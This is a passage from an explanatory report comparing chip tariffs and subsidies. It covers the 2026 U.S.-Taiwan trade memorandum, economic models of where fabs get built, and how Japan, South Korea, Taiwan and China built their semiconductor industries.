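The United States and Taiwan signed a memorandum on trade and investment on January 15, 2026, the day after the proclamation. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's fact sheet *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production. Taiwan will also provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees to help its companies borrow for further projects. The fact sheet gives no deadline for either sum.

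In return, the United States capped its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15% and promised special treatment under any future chip tariff. A Taiwanese company building new capacity in the United States may import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying Section 232 duty. Imports above that quota get a reduced rate. After the company finishes the fab, its quota falls to 1.5 times the new capacity.

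Suppose a company plans an American fab that can process 30,000 wafers a month. During construction, it can import chips from 75,000 wafers a month without paying duty. Once the fab is finished, the quota falls to 45,000, but the company can make the other 30,000 in the United States. It can therefore sell Americans chips from 75,000 wafers a month duty-free both before and after the fab opens. The company isn't penalized for finishing the fab, but it also gets the full benefit before the fab makes any chips. The larger quota lasts only for an "approved construction period", so the policy's effect depends heavily on how long a period officials approve.

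By the same arithmetic, a company that sells Americans chips from 100,000 wafers a month needs new American capacity of 40,000 wafers a month to avoid duty altogether. Lutnick has described a much larger goal, saying the deal called for Taiwan to move 40% of its chip production to the United States. The fact sheet contains no such target, and Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's vice premier and lead trade negotiator, called the goal "impossible" in February.

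The fact sheet also doesn't define capacity. If officials count wafers, a company could build a fab for mature chips and use its quota to import leading-edge ones, which are worth far more per wafer. If they count the value of the chips, a leading-edge fab would earn a much larger quota than a mature one. The choice could decide whether the fabs built in the United States under the deal make AI chips or mostly cheaper ones.

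The two governments reached a wider trade agreement in February. USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* confirms the special treatment for chips and notes that Taiwan's legislature has to review the agreement. In May, Cheng said she hoped the tariff would not come too soon, and she was still asking Washington to settle each company's quota and the products it covers before imposing any tariff, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan seeks reassurances as U.S. weighs potential semiconductor tariffs* (2026).

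Taiwan's chips were entering the United States duty-free at the time, so the quotas save its companies nothing unless a second phase of tariffs takes effect. Taiwan promised investment partly to protect itself against a tariff that the United States may never impose.

### The case for tariffs

Tariffs raise money as long as imports continue, while the ten subsidized fabs in the last section's example cost taxpayers $90 billion. A tariff with no exemptions would have brought in tens of billions of dollars from processing units alone in the first half of 2026, even if buyers had cut back somewhat. But this revenue shrinks as production moves home, so a tariff that keeps raising large sums year after year isn't moving many factories.

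American Compass, a conservative think tank, argues that the tax is justified even though buyers pay more. Its founder, Oren Cass, says that making things at home benefits a country in ways that buyers looking for the lowest price ignore. With chips, a company that saves $5,000 by importing a processor from Taiwan doesn't consider that a war there could cut off everyone's supply. American Compass has proposed a 10% tariff on all imports, which would rise by five percentage points after each year the country runs a trade deficit. Companies could plan around such a rule more easily than around a president's announcements.

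The Coalition for a Prosperous America, which lobbies for domestic producers, emphasizes demand in the home market. A tariff on processors from Taiwan would give NVIDIA and AMD a reason to order from Intel or from TSMC's Phoenix fabs. Intel says its Ohio fab needs customers, which a construction grant doesn't supply. The tariff would also protect American fabs if foreign governments subsidized a glut of chips, as China did with flat-panel displays.

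Tariffs also give the government bargaining power, and the Taiwan deal is the best example. Lutnick counts $1.2 trillion of promised investment in American chip production. It is hard to say how much of this the tariff threat produced, because companies were also responding to subsidies and demand for AI chips. Other concerns can outweigh the threat. Solidigm, a subsidiary of SK Hynix, recently scrapped a $45 billion plan for two memory plants in New York after its parent failed to get American export licenses for a factory in China.

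### The case against tariffs

A tariff on chips makes it more expensive for companies in the United States to produce goods that use them. The administration also wants data centers built in the country, and these are exempt from the tariff. One industry group, whose members would pay the tariff, estimates that ending the exemption would add 15.6% to the cost of building a data center.

A broad tariff could also make fabs more expensive to build. The proclamation lets the president consider tariffs on chipmaking machines, and extreme ultraviolet lithography machines have no American supplier. TSMC's proposed Texas campus would need $14 billion of tools and equipment. If TSMC imported all of it, a 25% tariff would cost $3.5 billion, nearly half of what the 35% tax credit could return on the whole $22.6 billion project. Some of the tools would come from American manufacturers, so the real cost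 would be lower, but the government would still take back part of its subsidy.

The presidential discretion that makes tariff threats useful in negotiations also makes tariffs a less certain incentive to build, because a president can change or end a Section 232 tariff by proclamation. The fab in the earlier example needed nearly seven years of a 25% tariff after opening to make up for its higher construction cost. A company that breaks ground now would open its fab around the time Trump leaves office, and would be relying on his successors to keep the tariff. A cautious company would give the tariff little weight in its plans and might prefer a smaller subsidy that it can collect during construction.

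Tariff exemptions protect buyers, but they remove much of the reason to build fabs in the United States. As long as data centers can import processors without duty, American fabs gain no price advantage with the biggest buyers of AI chips. If the administration ends the exemption before enough American fabs are open, those buyers will pay the full tariff on chips they can't get at home.

Lutnick's plan has a similar problem with the most advanced processors. TSMC, Samsung and Intel make nearly all of them, and all three have fabs open or under construction in the United States. If building there is enough for an exemption, most AI processors will still enter duty-free, and an Intel fab in Ohio will gain little advantage over a TSMC fab in Taiwan. The offset would still reward companies for building, but a quota like Taiwan's gives them no reason to build more than they need to cover their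 American sales.

Duties could be much higher for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix makes its memory chips mainly in South Korea, and its $4 billion plant in Indiana will package them into HBM from the second half of 2029. Samsung's Texas fabs make processors, not memory. These companies are the two largest HBM suppliers, and whether they would pay the new tariff depends on whether officials exempt imported memory in return for a packaging plant or a processor fab.

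## What economic models find when they compare the two tools

The $20 billion fab in the earlier examples had invented costs. *Industrial Policy, Location Choice, and Firm Performance in High-Tech Manufacturing* (Zhuo and Tiew, 2025) uses records of real orders and factories to simulate what TSMC would have earned if it had built Fab 14 in the United States instead of Taiwan, where it opened in 2004. In the simulation, subsidies at the original CHIPS Act rates didn't make the American site worthwhile, but a modest tariff did. The result depends on several assumptions, some of which fit AI chips poorly.

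### A bidding model of the chip market

Zhuo and Tiew would have preferred to study TSMC's Arizona fabs, but their data end in 2015. They chose Fab 14 because TSMC developed it in a similar way, taking four years from announcement to production, building in phases and upgrading the fab as it went. Fab 14 started with 130 nm chips, the most advanced at the time, and reached 40 nm in 2008. Then TSMC stopped upgrading it, and it became a mature-chip fab.

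The economists used a survey of almost 12,000 wafer orders and a database of the world's fabs. In their model, a chip designer needs a fixed number of wafers, and every foundry with suitable capacity bids for the order. The bids fall until only one foundry is left. The winner therefore charges roughly the runner-up's cost, and its profit is the difference between that price and its own cost.

Zhuo and Tiew worked out the foundries' costs by finding the values that best reproduced actual prices, revenues and profit margins. They estimate that producing a wafer in North America instead of Taiwan adds 9.43% to its cost. A foundry saves 7.96% if it is in the same region as the buyer, for example through cheaper transport or local subsidies. TSMC's costs are about 14% lower than a typical small foundry's, wherever it produces.

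If a typical foundry makes a wafer for $1,000, these estimates put TSMC's cost at about $766 in Taiwan and $861 in the United States, or $781 if the buyer is also American. If the foundry with the next-lowest cost is foreign and makes a wafer for $950, TSMC earns $184 on a wafer made in Taiwan and $169 on one made in the United States for an American buyer, so the move costs it little. TSMC earns only $89 on an American-made wafer if the buyer is Chinese.

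Zhuo and Tiew model a tariff as an extra cost to American buyers, equal to 10% of the typical foundry's cost. Here that foundry's cost is $100, so the tariff adds $10. The table shows the effect on an American order.

| Where TSMC makes the wafer | Tariff | Buyer pays | TSMC's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | None | $950 | $184 |
| United States | None | $950 | $169 |
| Taiwan | $100 | $1,050 | $184 |
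| United States | $100 | $1,050 | $269 |

If TSMC stays in Taiwan, the tariff applies to both bidders, so the buyer pays it and TSMC earns the same as before. If TSMC moves, only the runner-up faces the tariff, and TSMC can raise its price by $100.

### The results for Fab 14

Zhuo and Tiew trained a neural network on past investment projects to estimate what Fab 14 would have cost in the United States. It predicted $7.8 billion, about $1.2 billion more than in Taiwan. They then simulated the whole company's profits from 2004 to 2015, because orders can shift between its fabs. With Fab 14 in Taiwan, the simulated profit was $74.0 billion, close to the actual $77.1 billion. Moving the fab to the United States in the simulation reduced profit by $1.8 billion.

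Zhuo and Tiew value the subsidies at $1.3 billion, with $0.8 billion from a 10% grant and $0.5 billion from a tax credit. This covers the extra investment but not the lost profit, so TSMC would have been $1.7 billion worse off in the United States.

The economists then added policies like those of recent years to their model. Export controls that stopped TSMC from selling its most advanced chips to Chinese buyers cost the company $6.1 billion, and Chinese tax breaks for rival foundries cost it $3.4 billion. Together they cost $9.0 billion, less than the sum of the two, because some of the lost customers were the same. Moving Fab 14 to the United States cost another $1.6 billion, about the same as it did without these policies. Export controls therefore gave TSMC no reason to move, because it would have lost the same Chinese customers from either location.

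Adding the tariff reversed the result. TSMC earned $65.0 billion if Fab 14 stayed in Taiwan, the same as before the tariff, and $70.9 billion if the fab moved. The $5.9 billion gain far exceeds the $1.2 billion of extra investment, so TSMC would have moved without any subsidy.

### What the tax credit is worth

The $0.5 billion for the tax credit looks too low. The credit was 25% of investment, and 25% of $7.8 billion is $1.95 billion. Zhuo and Tiew say they applied a 21% federal and a 5% state tax rate, and 26% of $1.95 billion is about $0.5 billion. They seem to have treated the credit as a deduction from taxable income, but a credit reduces the tax itself, so it is worth the full $1.95 billion.

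The credit may be worth somewhat less in practice. Companies normally deduct the cost of a factory from their taxable income over several years, but they can't deduct the part that a credit has paid for. At a 26% tax rate, losing that deduction would reduce the credit's value by about a quarter.

The next table recalculates TSMC's gain or loss from moving, with export controls and Chinese tax breaks in place. Without support, the move costs TSMC $2.8 billion, which is $1.2 billion in extra investment plus $1.6 billion in lost profit.

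| Policy | Support for the fab | Gain or loss from moving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% grant and 25% credit, as Zhuo and Tiew value them | $1.3 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| 10% grant and 25% credit at face value | $2.7 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 10% grant and 35% credit at face value | $3.5 billion | +$0.7 billion |
| 10% grant and 35% credit, less lost deductions | $2.8 billion | About zero |
| Tariff, no subsidy | None | +$4.7 billion |

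The tariff still gives TSMC the larger gain, but the finding that subsidies can't make the move profitable no longer holds. TSMC nearly breaks even at the original credit rate. At the current 35%, it comes out ahead or roughly even, depending on the lost deductions. These margins are too small to be sure whether TSMC gains or loses, since Zhuo and Tiew's estimate of the extra investment alone ranges from $0.6 billion to $1.8 billion.

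A larger gain for TSMC also doesn't make the tariff a better policy. A government only has to make the move slightly profitable to get the fab built. Any gain beyond that is extra profit for the company, and in this case American chip buyers pay for much of it.

### Late profits and old chips

Almost all of the profit the tariff adds comes in the later years, after TSMC has stopped upgrading the fab. Zhuo and Tiew give profits from every year equal weight, but companies value a dollar today more than a dollar in ten years, and they can't be sure that a tariff will last.

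If the $5.9 billion arrives in equal parts from 2011 to 2015 and TSMC discounts future profits by 10% a year, the gain is worth about $2.5 billion in 2004, when the fab opens. That still justifies the extra investment. But if TSMC also sees a 50% chance that a president will cancel the tariff before 2011, which would turn the gain into the $1.6 billion loss, the expected gain falls to about $0.9 billion, and TSMC stays in Taiwan.

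Subsidies look better under the same assumptions. If the $1.6 billion loss also comes in the later years, its 2004 value is only about $0.7 billion. Including the extra investment, the move costs TSMC $1.9 billion. A 10% grant and a 25% credit at face value would more than cover this, so TSMC would choose the United States.

The timing also matters for AI. Between 2005 and 2010, when Fab 14 made some of the most advanced chips in the world, producing them in the United States would have cost TSMC little. Few foundries could compete, and most buyers of the newest chips were American, so the 7.96% benefit of being near the buyer nearly canceled the 9.43% handicap. The losses would have come later, when more foundries could make 40 nm chips and more of the buyers were in Asia.

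The main obstacle to a leading-edge fab in the United States is therefore the cost of building it, which grants and tax credits reduce directly. The tariff mostly helps an aging fab sell mature chips, which matter little for AI safety. TSMC would still consider the fab's later years when choosing a site, but a government could also pay for upgrades that keep the fab at the leading edge.

This argument depends on the 7.96% benefit, which may not apply to AI chips. Zhuo and Tiew inferred most of it from how Chinese buyers divided their orders between foundries in mainland China and Taiwan, and applied it to American buyers too. Chinese buyers may have had political reasons to order at home. An AI processor made in Phoenix also saves little on transport if it has to go to Taiwan for packaging. Without the benefit, TSMC's profit on the American wafer in the first example would fall from $169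 to $89, and a construction subsidy alone would be less likely to attract the fab.

### Rivals and buyers

In Zhuo and Tiew's model, only one fab moves. The tariff is so valuable to TSMC because its rivals are still abroad and have to pay it. If the runner-up also had an American fab, or an exemption for building one, it could bid without the tariff and TSMC could no longer raise its price by $100. Under Lutnick's plan, the main leading-edge chipmakers could all be exempt, so the $5.9 billion gain is a poor guide to what his tariff would do for a leading-edge fab.

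Zhuo and Tiew also assume that buyers order the same number of wafers whatever the price. They defend this by noting that chips made up only 21 to 26% of the value of electronic systems in those years, but they acknowledge that buyers of processors for large computing clusters may be more sensitive to price. Miao (2024) estimates in *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* that a 10% rise in the price of advanced wafers reduces orders by about 13%. If buyers responded that strongly in the example, the tariff would add less to TSMC's gain from moving, but the move would still be profitable. Miao's estimate comes mostly from chips for computers and phones, and AI companies may behave differently during a shortage, when they buy nearly everything they can get.

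The more serious omission is the cost to buyers, which Zhuo and Tiew expect to be significant but don't measure. For example, a buyer willing to pay up to $33,000 for an AI processor would buy one if a subsidy brought the American price down to $30,000, but not if a tariff left it at $35,000. The standard economic argument for subsidies over tariffs is that tariffs prevent purchases like this one, and it doesn't apply if demand is fixed.

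A full comparison would count these losses along with the tariff's revenue and the cost of the subsidy. *From Trade War to Green Transition* (Barwick, Collison and colleagues, 2026) attempts this for electric vehicles. In its model, a government chooses tariffs and production subsidies together, uses tariff revenue to fund the subsidies, and weighs the effects on consumers and domestic companies. A version for chips would have to replace the environmental benefits with the value of a secure supply.

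### Subsidies as insurance

Miao puts a value on secure supply by asking when a subsidy leaves American consumers better off. Each quarter, before learning whether trade will continue, chipmakers in the model decide how much capacity to have in the United States, China and the rest of the world. In a normal quarter, they can ship chips anywhere. If a war, pandemic or trade dispute closes the borders, each fab can supply only its own region, so Americans have only the chips made in the United States.

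If there is no risk of disruption, the best policy can be to do nothing. Miao estimates that capacity costs 7.5% more in the United States than in East Asia before government support, and a subsidy too small to close that gap attracts no fabs. A larger subsidy would attract fabs and lower chip prices, but American taxpayers would pay for all of it while the whole world benefited from the lower prices.

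As the risk rises, domestic fabs become more valuable. With a 20% risk, the best subsidy is 16.7% of the investment, and American consumers gain 3.5% after the cost of the subsidy. With a 35% risk, the best rate is 25%, the CHIPS Act's original credit, and the gain is 6%. The current 35% credit would be worth its cost only if the risk were even higher, and the grants add to that subsidy.

These risks are very high because they apply to every quarter. At 35%, trade in chips would stop in about one quarter out of three. Miao based the 20% figure on an index of geopolitical tension and acknowledges that the true probability is hard to establish. But the model's disruptions are temporary, and Miao finds that a small risk of a permanent break in trade has about the same effects as a much larger risk of temporary ones. Someone who fears a lasting conflict over Taiwan could therefore justify a 25%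 subsidy at a much lower probability.

Other countries may benefit too. With a 20% risk, a 25% American subsidy makes consumers elsewhere 4.6% better off, mostly by speeding up innovation. This assumes that American fabs cost about as much to run as foreign ones. If they were much more expensive, the subsidy would mostly move capacity from one place to another, and other countries could end up worse off.

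Miao's model doesn't include tariffs, but a disruption affects a chipmaker much like a tariff so high that nobody imports. As the risk of disruption rises, companies in the model spread their fabs across regions without any subsidy. A credible tariff threat might therefore achieve part of what a subsidy does, which fits with Taiwan's 2026 investment promises.

Miao also tests whether the CHIPS Act's guardrails slow China's progress. In the simulation, TSMC and Samsung can't build in China, so SMIC, China's largest foundry, has the Chinese market to itself whenever trade stops. With a 20% risk of that happening, the value of SMIC's next upgrade rises by 113%. The guardrails slow SMIC down only if they also more than double its research costs by keeping out foreign know-how. If trade stopped completely, they would have to triple those costs.

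### Learning by doing

In Zhuo and Tiew's simulation, the American cost handicap stays the same for more than a decade, but in practice learning by doing may shrink it. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimate a learning rate of about 22%, using 2004 to 2019 data from the same industry survey. This usually means that the cost of a wafer falls by 22% each time experience doubles. A $1,000 wafer would cost $780 after one doubling and about $608 after two.

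A foundry gains experience in this sense from making one kind of chip, from the other kinds it makes, and from what foundries in other countries make. Goldberg and her co-authors infer the learning across borders from prices. Taiwan and Japan started producing 90 nm chips at high prices, which then dropped quickly, while China entered later at a much lower price. China seems to have benefited from what Taiwan and Japan had learned, perhaps through shared equipment suppliers or customers. The estimated learning rate is much smaller when the economists leave out this kind of learning.

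Goldberg and her co-authors explain why learning by doing, often cited as a reason to subsidize chip factories, isn't a sufficient one. If a company keeps all the benefits of its experience, it has good reason to accept early losses without government help. If its experience also helps other companies, it will produce too little from society's point of view, and a subsidy can correct this. But some of those companies are abroad, so the country that pays for the subsidy doesn't get the full benefit. The economists plan to simulate subsidies in future work, so their paper doesn't show which tool is better.

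Their estimates still have some bearing on the choice. A foundry learns by making wafers, and a construction grant doesn't reward it for making more of them. A subsidy for each wafer would. It would also lower the price and bring in more orders, and the added production would reduce later costs. A tariff also sends more orders to domestic fabs, an effect that Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman's simulation of Japan's memory chip industry in the 1980s relied on. But a tariff takes orders away from foreign fabs, and American fabs learn from foreign fabs too.

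Goldberg and her co-authors also find that production costs in the United States were about 4% lower than in Taiwan after they account for wages, experience and chip quality. They attribute the difference to subsidies, though it could reflect other factors they didn't measure. If they are right, Taiwan's cost advantage comes largely from lower wages and longer experience. An American fab could then close part of the gap by producing more, and Zhuo and Tiew's estimate of the later losses would be too high.

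### The cost to the wider economy

ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports*, published in June 2026, estimates what a tariff on all imported chips would cost the United States. The think tank opposes chip tariffs.

| Tariff | Loss of GDP growth, first year | Loss of GDP growth, tenth year | Total loss per person over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06% | 0.17% | $1,454 |
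| 25% | 0.19% | 0.60% | $4,825 |
| 50% | 0.40% | 1.94% | $12,825 |

Imported chips already faced an average tariff of 2.42% in 2025, so a 25% tariff would add 22.6 percentage points. ITIF treats this as a 22.6% increase in the price of computers, phones and other electronics, and assumes that buyers would purchase 26% less. It applies that 26% to the $48.1 billion of chips imported in 2025 and gets a drop of $12.5 billion. Businesses would then have less equipment, which would slow economic growth.

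The price increase is far too large, because chips are only one part of a computer. If they make up about a quarter of its value, a 22.6% increase in chip prices makes the computer about 6% more expensive. But ITIF makes an opposite mistake in the same step by applying the drop in demand to the value of the chips instead of the value of the electronics that contain them, which would be about four times as large. The two mistakes cancel out, so correcting both leaves the $12.5 billion estimate unchanged.

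The larger problem with the estimate is that ITIF compares the $12.5 billion with a national stock of computer and communications equipment worth $396 billion. It derives that stock from manufacturers' equipment alone, but the chips also go to data centers, offices and households. If the true national stock were four times as large, the estimated first-year loss would fall from 0.19% to about 0.05%.

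The ten-year losses are even less reliable. ITIF assumes that the equipment loses 22.8% of its value each year, and its figures imply that only imported chips replace it. On that basis, the stock would shrink by 10.7% in the first year even without a tariff, compared with 13.8% under a 25% tariff. The same tariff then does more harm each year because the stock is smaller, which helps explain why the estimated loss triples by the tenth year.

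The true cost could also be higher if the tariff covered servers and other computers. It would then apply to far more than $48.1 billion of imports, since imports of processing units alone came to about three times that in the first half of 2026. The cost could be lower because ITIF doesn't subtract any benefit from the tariff revenue or from new American fabs. ITIF recommends extending the tax credit instead, but it doesn't estimate what the taxes to pay for the credit would cost the economy.

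## How Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China built their chip industries

Governments rarely make the simple choice between one tariff and one subsidy that economists usually model. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China all started behind the American companies that invented the chip, and each government used several policies at once.

| | Import protection | Main sources of money | Foreign technology |
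|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Quotas until the mid-1970s, then informal barriers | Banks in the same business group, some research subsidies | Licenses approved by the trade ministry |
| South Korea | Protected home market | Subsidized loans, public research | Licenses, alliances, purchases of American firms |
| Taiwan | Little use to a foundry with foreign customers | State pilot plant, state investment, cheap loans, tax breaks | License from RCA |
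| China | Low tariffs since 2001 | State investment funds, local subsidies | Joint ventures, now limited by export controls |

### Japan's closed market and its research project

From the 1950s, Japan's trade and industry ministry, MITI, decided which companies could license foreign technology. It guaranteed their payments, and in 40% of the cases it reviewed, it forced changes that favored the Japanese company, as Goldberg and colleagues report. It also required foreign companies that licensed a technology to make it available to every Japanese company that asked, as Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong explain in *Chips in Japan* (2025), so one license could spread a technique through the whole industry.

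Japan also limited chip imports with quotas and all but banned foreign investment in chipmaking. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) dates the end of these rules to 1975, but the American share of the Japanese market hardly changed afterwards. The ten largest Japanese chipmakers made about 80% of the country's chips and bought half of them, trading with each other under long-standing arrangements. American producers accused the government of encouraging this, though their evidence was anecdotal. If Japanese buyers were keeping foreign chips out on their own, another government couldn't easily copy that protection.

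Bank credit helped Japanese companies as well. Many belonged to business groups that included a large bank, so they could keep building fabs during recessions, when their American rivals stopped. After the 1974–75 recession, American companies invested too little to meet the surge in demand, and by 1979 Japan had 40% of the market for 16-kilobit memory chips. From 1978 to 1985, Japanese companies spent about 28% of their sales on factories and equipment, compared with 16% for American companies. Between 1978 and 1986, the American share of the world DRAM market fell from 70% to 20%, while Japan's rose from under 30% to 75%.

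Japan's best-known government program was a joint research project on very large scale integration (VLSI), which packs far more circuits onto each chip. From 1976 to 1980, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba shared a laboratory, where they worked on basic manufacturing techniques but not on products. The project cost about 73 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion, according to METI, the ministry that succeeded MITI. METI credits the project with the most advanced circuit-making technology of its time and links it to the rise in Japan's share of the world chip market from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988.

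The project's importance is disputed. By METI's own estimate, government subsidies to the participating companies never exceeded about half a percent of their sales. Negrine and colleagues say that the companies didn't send their best engineers to the joint projects. American producers claimed in 1983 that Japan's chip industry had received between $507 million and $2 billion in state support over seven years, but their estimate included tax breaks and other advantages, and they were lobbying for help themselves.

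### What protection did for Japan's 16K chips

Japan's closed market may have mattered more than the research money. In *Market Access and International Competition* (1986, final version 1988), Baldwin and Krugman simulated competition in 16K memory chips, the first chips that Japan exported on a large scale.

In the model, each company chooses how much capacity to build when a new generation of chips appears. As many as 95% of the first chips may be defective, but that share falls as a company gains experience, so a company that sells more ends up with lower costs. A protected home market guarantees some of those sales, and the lower costs then help the company compete abroad.

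Baldwin and Krugman modeled the industry as six identical American companies and three identical Japanese ones. They had no direct data on costs, so they inferred them from the average price, $1.47 in both countries, by assuming that every company broke even. By this estimate, the American companies' costs would have been about 6% lower than the Japanese companies' at the same output. The model also predicted that American companies would sell far more chips in Japan than they did. Baldwin and Krugman attributed the difference to protection and calculated that a 26% tariff would have had the same effect.

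They then removed this implicit tariff and, in a separate simulation, had both countries impose 100% tariffs on each other's chips.

| | Protected Japanese market | Free trade | Trade war |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Japanese companies | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Price in the United States | $1.47 | $1.30 | $1.49 |
| Price in Japan | $1.47 | $1.37 | $2.19 |

In the simulation, no Japanese company enters the market under free trade. A Japanese company would sell less at home, which would raise its costs and reduce its sales further, until production became unprofitable. Protection therefore creates the Japanese exporters, but it also makes Japan worse off, because Japanese buyers pay 7% more for their chips and the companies only break even. A government that wants chip factories for security might still accept that loss.

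In a trade war, Japan gets five chipmakers, but each sells less and has higher costs, and prices in Japan rise by almost half. The United States loses much less because its market is larger.

Baldwin and Krugman describe their results as preliminary. Their 26% figure counts everything that kept American chips out of Japan as protection, but some buyers may have preferred Japanese chips. Hewlett-Packard reported in 1981 that Japanese 16K chips had far fewer defects than American ones. To explain how so many companies survived, Baldwin and Krugman had to assume that the companies competed much less aggressively than standard theory predicts. The model may therefore exaggerate the advantage of large sales, and with it the effect of protection.

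The finding that protection hurt Japan has a different weakness, because Baldwin and Krugman's model stops at the end of the 16K generation. Japanese companies went on to dominate the next one, the 64K chip. Some people in the industry believed that a company needed experience with one generation to succeed in the next. If they were right, protection brought Japan later gains that the model leaves out.

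### The 1986 agreement and the 1987 tariffs

During a slump in 1985, American chipmakers accused their Japanese rivals of dumping, or selling at unfairly low prices. The US Commerce Department calculated preliminary duties that averaged almost 40% on the newest Japanese memory chips. To avoid them, Japan signed the US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement in 1986.

The agreement replaced the duties with minimum prices, which the Commerce Department set each quarter for each Japanese company based on its reported costs. Japan also promised to discourage cheap sales in other countries. A secret letter mentioned the American industry's hope that foreign companies would have slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years.

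Within weeks, the American price of a 256K memory chip had almost doubled. Chips stayed cheaper in Asia, so traders reportedly flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them over the border by car. Irwin notes that a car trunk holds about 25,000 chips, so a $2 price difference was worth more than $40,000 a trip.

The Reagan administration soon decided that Japan wasn't keeping its promises. In April 1987, it imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese laptops, desktop computers, televisions and power tools. Instead of chips, officials chose other goods made by the big Japanese chipmakers, such as NEC, Toshiba and Hitachi, and mostly ones that Americans could easily buy elsewhere. By November 1987, the administration had withdrawn the tariffs that punished Japan for dumping, which covered $135 million of goods. It kept the rest, which punished Japan for buying too few foreign chips,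 until 1991.

The tariffs worked as a threat. Japanese companies began to follow MITI's instructions to limit production, and dumping largely ended. The price of a 256K chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, partly because of the production limits and partly because computer makers were buying many more chips.

Japanese companies were among the main winners, making an estimated $1.2 billion in 1988 from the newer 1M chips alone. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, notes that about 90% of the memory producers whose profits the price floor guaranteed were Japanese. The floor also didn't apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers paid less for memory than their foreign rivals. Baldwin concludes that it harmed American industry more than Japanese industry. With an ordinary tariff, the US government would have collected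 much of the money that the price floor left with Japanese chipmakers.

The South Korean companies Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai also gained, because the agreement didn't restrict them and higher world prices helped them enter the market sooner. Two American companies, Texas Instruments and Micron, still made memory chips for sale, and Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988.

None of the American companies that had left the memory business came back. In 1989, several of them planned a joint memory producer called U.S. Memories, but it collapsed within months because it raised too little money and large buyers such as Apple wouldn't commit to future orders. Irwin cites a rough estimate that the agreement added about 2,300 American chip jobs and cost American buyers $1.2 billion, or about $520,000 per job. Foreign producers gained $835 million and American producers $260 million.

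Some results were better for the United States. Japanese companies opened new production lines there to avoid the price floors, much as chipmakers today might build there to avoid a tariff. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese market rose from 8.5% before the agreement to 20.2% at the end of 1992, though a weak Japanese economy helped. EPROM prices also didn't jump. These memory chips were under the same floors, but American companies had never stopped making them, so Japanese producers had less power to raise prices.

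Companies also found ways around the price floors. Motorola bought unpackaged memory chips from Toshiba and had them packaged in Malaysia, so the minimum price did not apply when it shipped them to the United States. Customs officials today have a similar problem with AI processors packaged abroad.

### South Korea's conglomerates

South Korea's government named chips a strategic product in its 1977–81 development plan, when the country was about as poor as Guatemala. It protected the home market, set up an industrial estate for chip and computer makers, and founded a research institute, ETRI, to work with private companies. The government paid for most of the country's chip research through the 1980s.

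South Korea relied on the chaebol, its large family-run conglomerates. Bown and Wang report that Samsung and Hyundai received subsidized credit. Memory chip makers must invest heavily and repeatedly to survive, because each new generation soon makes the last one obsolete. Cheap loans and profits from other businesses let the chaebol keep investing when a smaller company would have run out of money.

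South Korea's chip makers got most of their technology from abroad. Micron licensed some of it to Samsung in the early 1980s. Between 1983 and 1985, the three chaebol in the chip business formed 22 alliances with foreign companies, mostly American, and each bought companies in the United States to gain engineers and know-how. Japanese companies shared much less because they expected the Koreans to become competitors.

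The South Korean government also used its control over the telephone network's purchases to persuade foreign suppliers such as Ericsson to share some of their switching technology and train ETRI's staff. ETRI then designed a system better suited to countries with large rural populations, and private Korean companies manufactured it.

South Korea overtook Japan in DRAM by 1998, but its own policies were not the only reason. The American agreement with Japan raised memory prices just as Korean companies were entering the market, and a strong yen hurt Japanese exporters in the same years.

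American trade measures did little to stop the newcomers. After Micron accused South Korean producers of dumping in 1992, the Commerce Department announced a preliminary duty of 87.4% on Samsung, but cut it to 0.74% once Samsung supplied its cost data. South Korea's share of American chip imports rose from 6% in 1987 to 16% in 1999. During the financial crisis of the late 1990s, the South Korean government pushed two weaker producers to merge into what is now SK Hynix. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's HBM today, and American AI processors depend on it. A price floor meant to help American memory makers also helped create the companies that supply this memory.

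### Taiwan's public laboratory and TSMC

In the 1970s, few large companies in Taiwan could pay for a chip factory, so the state did much of the early work. The government's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) licensed chipmaking technology from the American company RCA and built a pilot plant. Over the following years, its engineers moved to processes closer to the leading edge, and the government carried the risk of failure.

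ITRI then passed its technology to private industry by licensing it and setting up new companies, including United Microelectronics and TSMC. The government helped found TSMC in 1987 with $100 million, about 0.5% of what a new leading-edge fab costs today. It also offered cheap loans, tax breaks and low-cost land in an industrial park.

Import protection could do little for TSMC, because it made chips for designers abroad. Its advantage came partly from its business model. Negrine and colleagues report that TSMC's charter barred it from designing or selling chips under its own name, so customers could trust it with their designs. Japanese manufacturers also made chips for others, but they asked for detailed knowledge of the products, and designers worried that the manufacturers would copy them. Many Japanese chipmakers also kept designing and making their own chips after the industry had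 split into designers and foundries, and their ample bank credit didn't lead them to a better strategy.

The Taiwanese government reduced its role as the industry matured. Goldberg and colleagues found no new government programs for chips in Taiwan between 2010 and 2022. Their database covers only new policies, however, so it would miss tax breaks that Taiwan introduced earlier and kept.

### China's Big Fund

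China has tried to build a chip industry since the 1960s. It has sought joint ventures with foreign companies since the 1980s but repeatedly failed to attract the partners it wanted. One explanation is that China exported many of the goods it made, so for a long time its home market was too small to persuade foreign chipmakers to trade technology for access.

China's government changed its approach in 2014 with the National Integrated Circuit Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which buys shares in chip companies. METI puts its initial budget at 138.7 billion yuan ($20.6 billion), and Goldberg and colleagues use a later estimate of $47 billion. Local governments also set up funds, which had about 333 billion yuan ($49.4 billion) in 2017. Nobody has a reliable total, because most support comes from provinces and cities and some estimates may count the same money twice.

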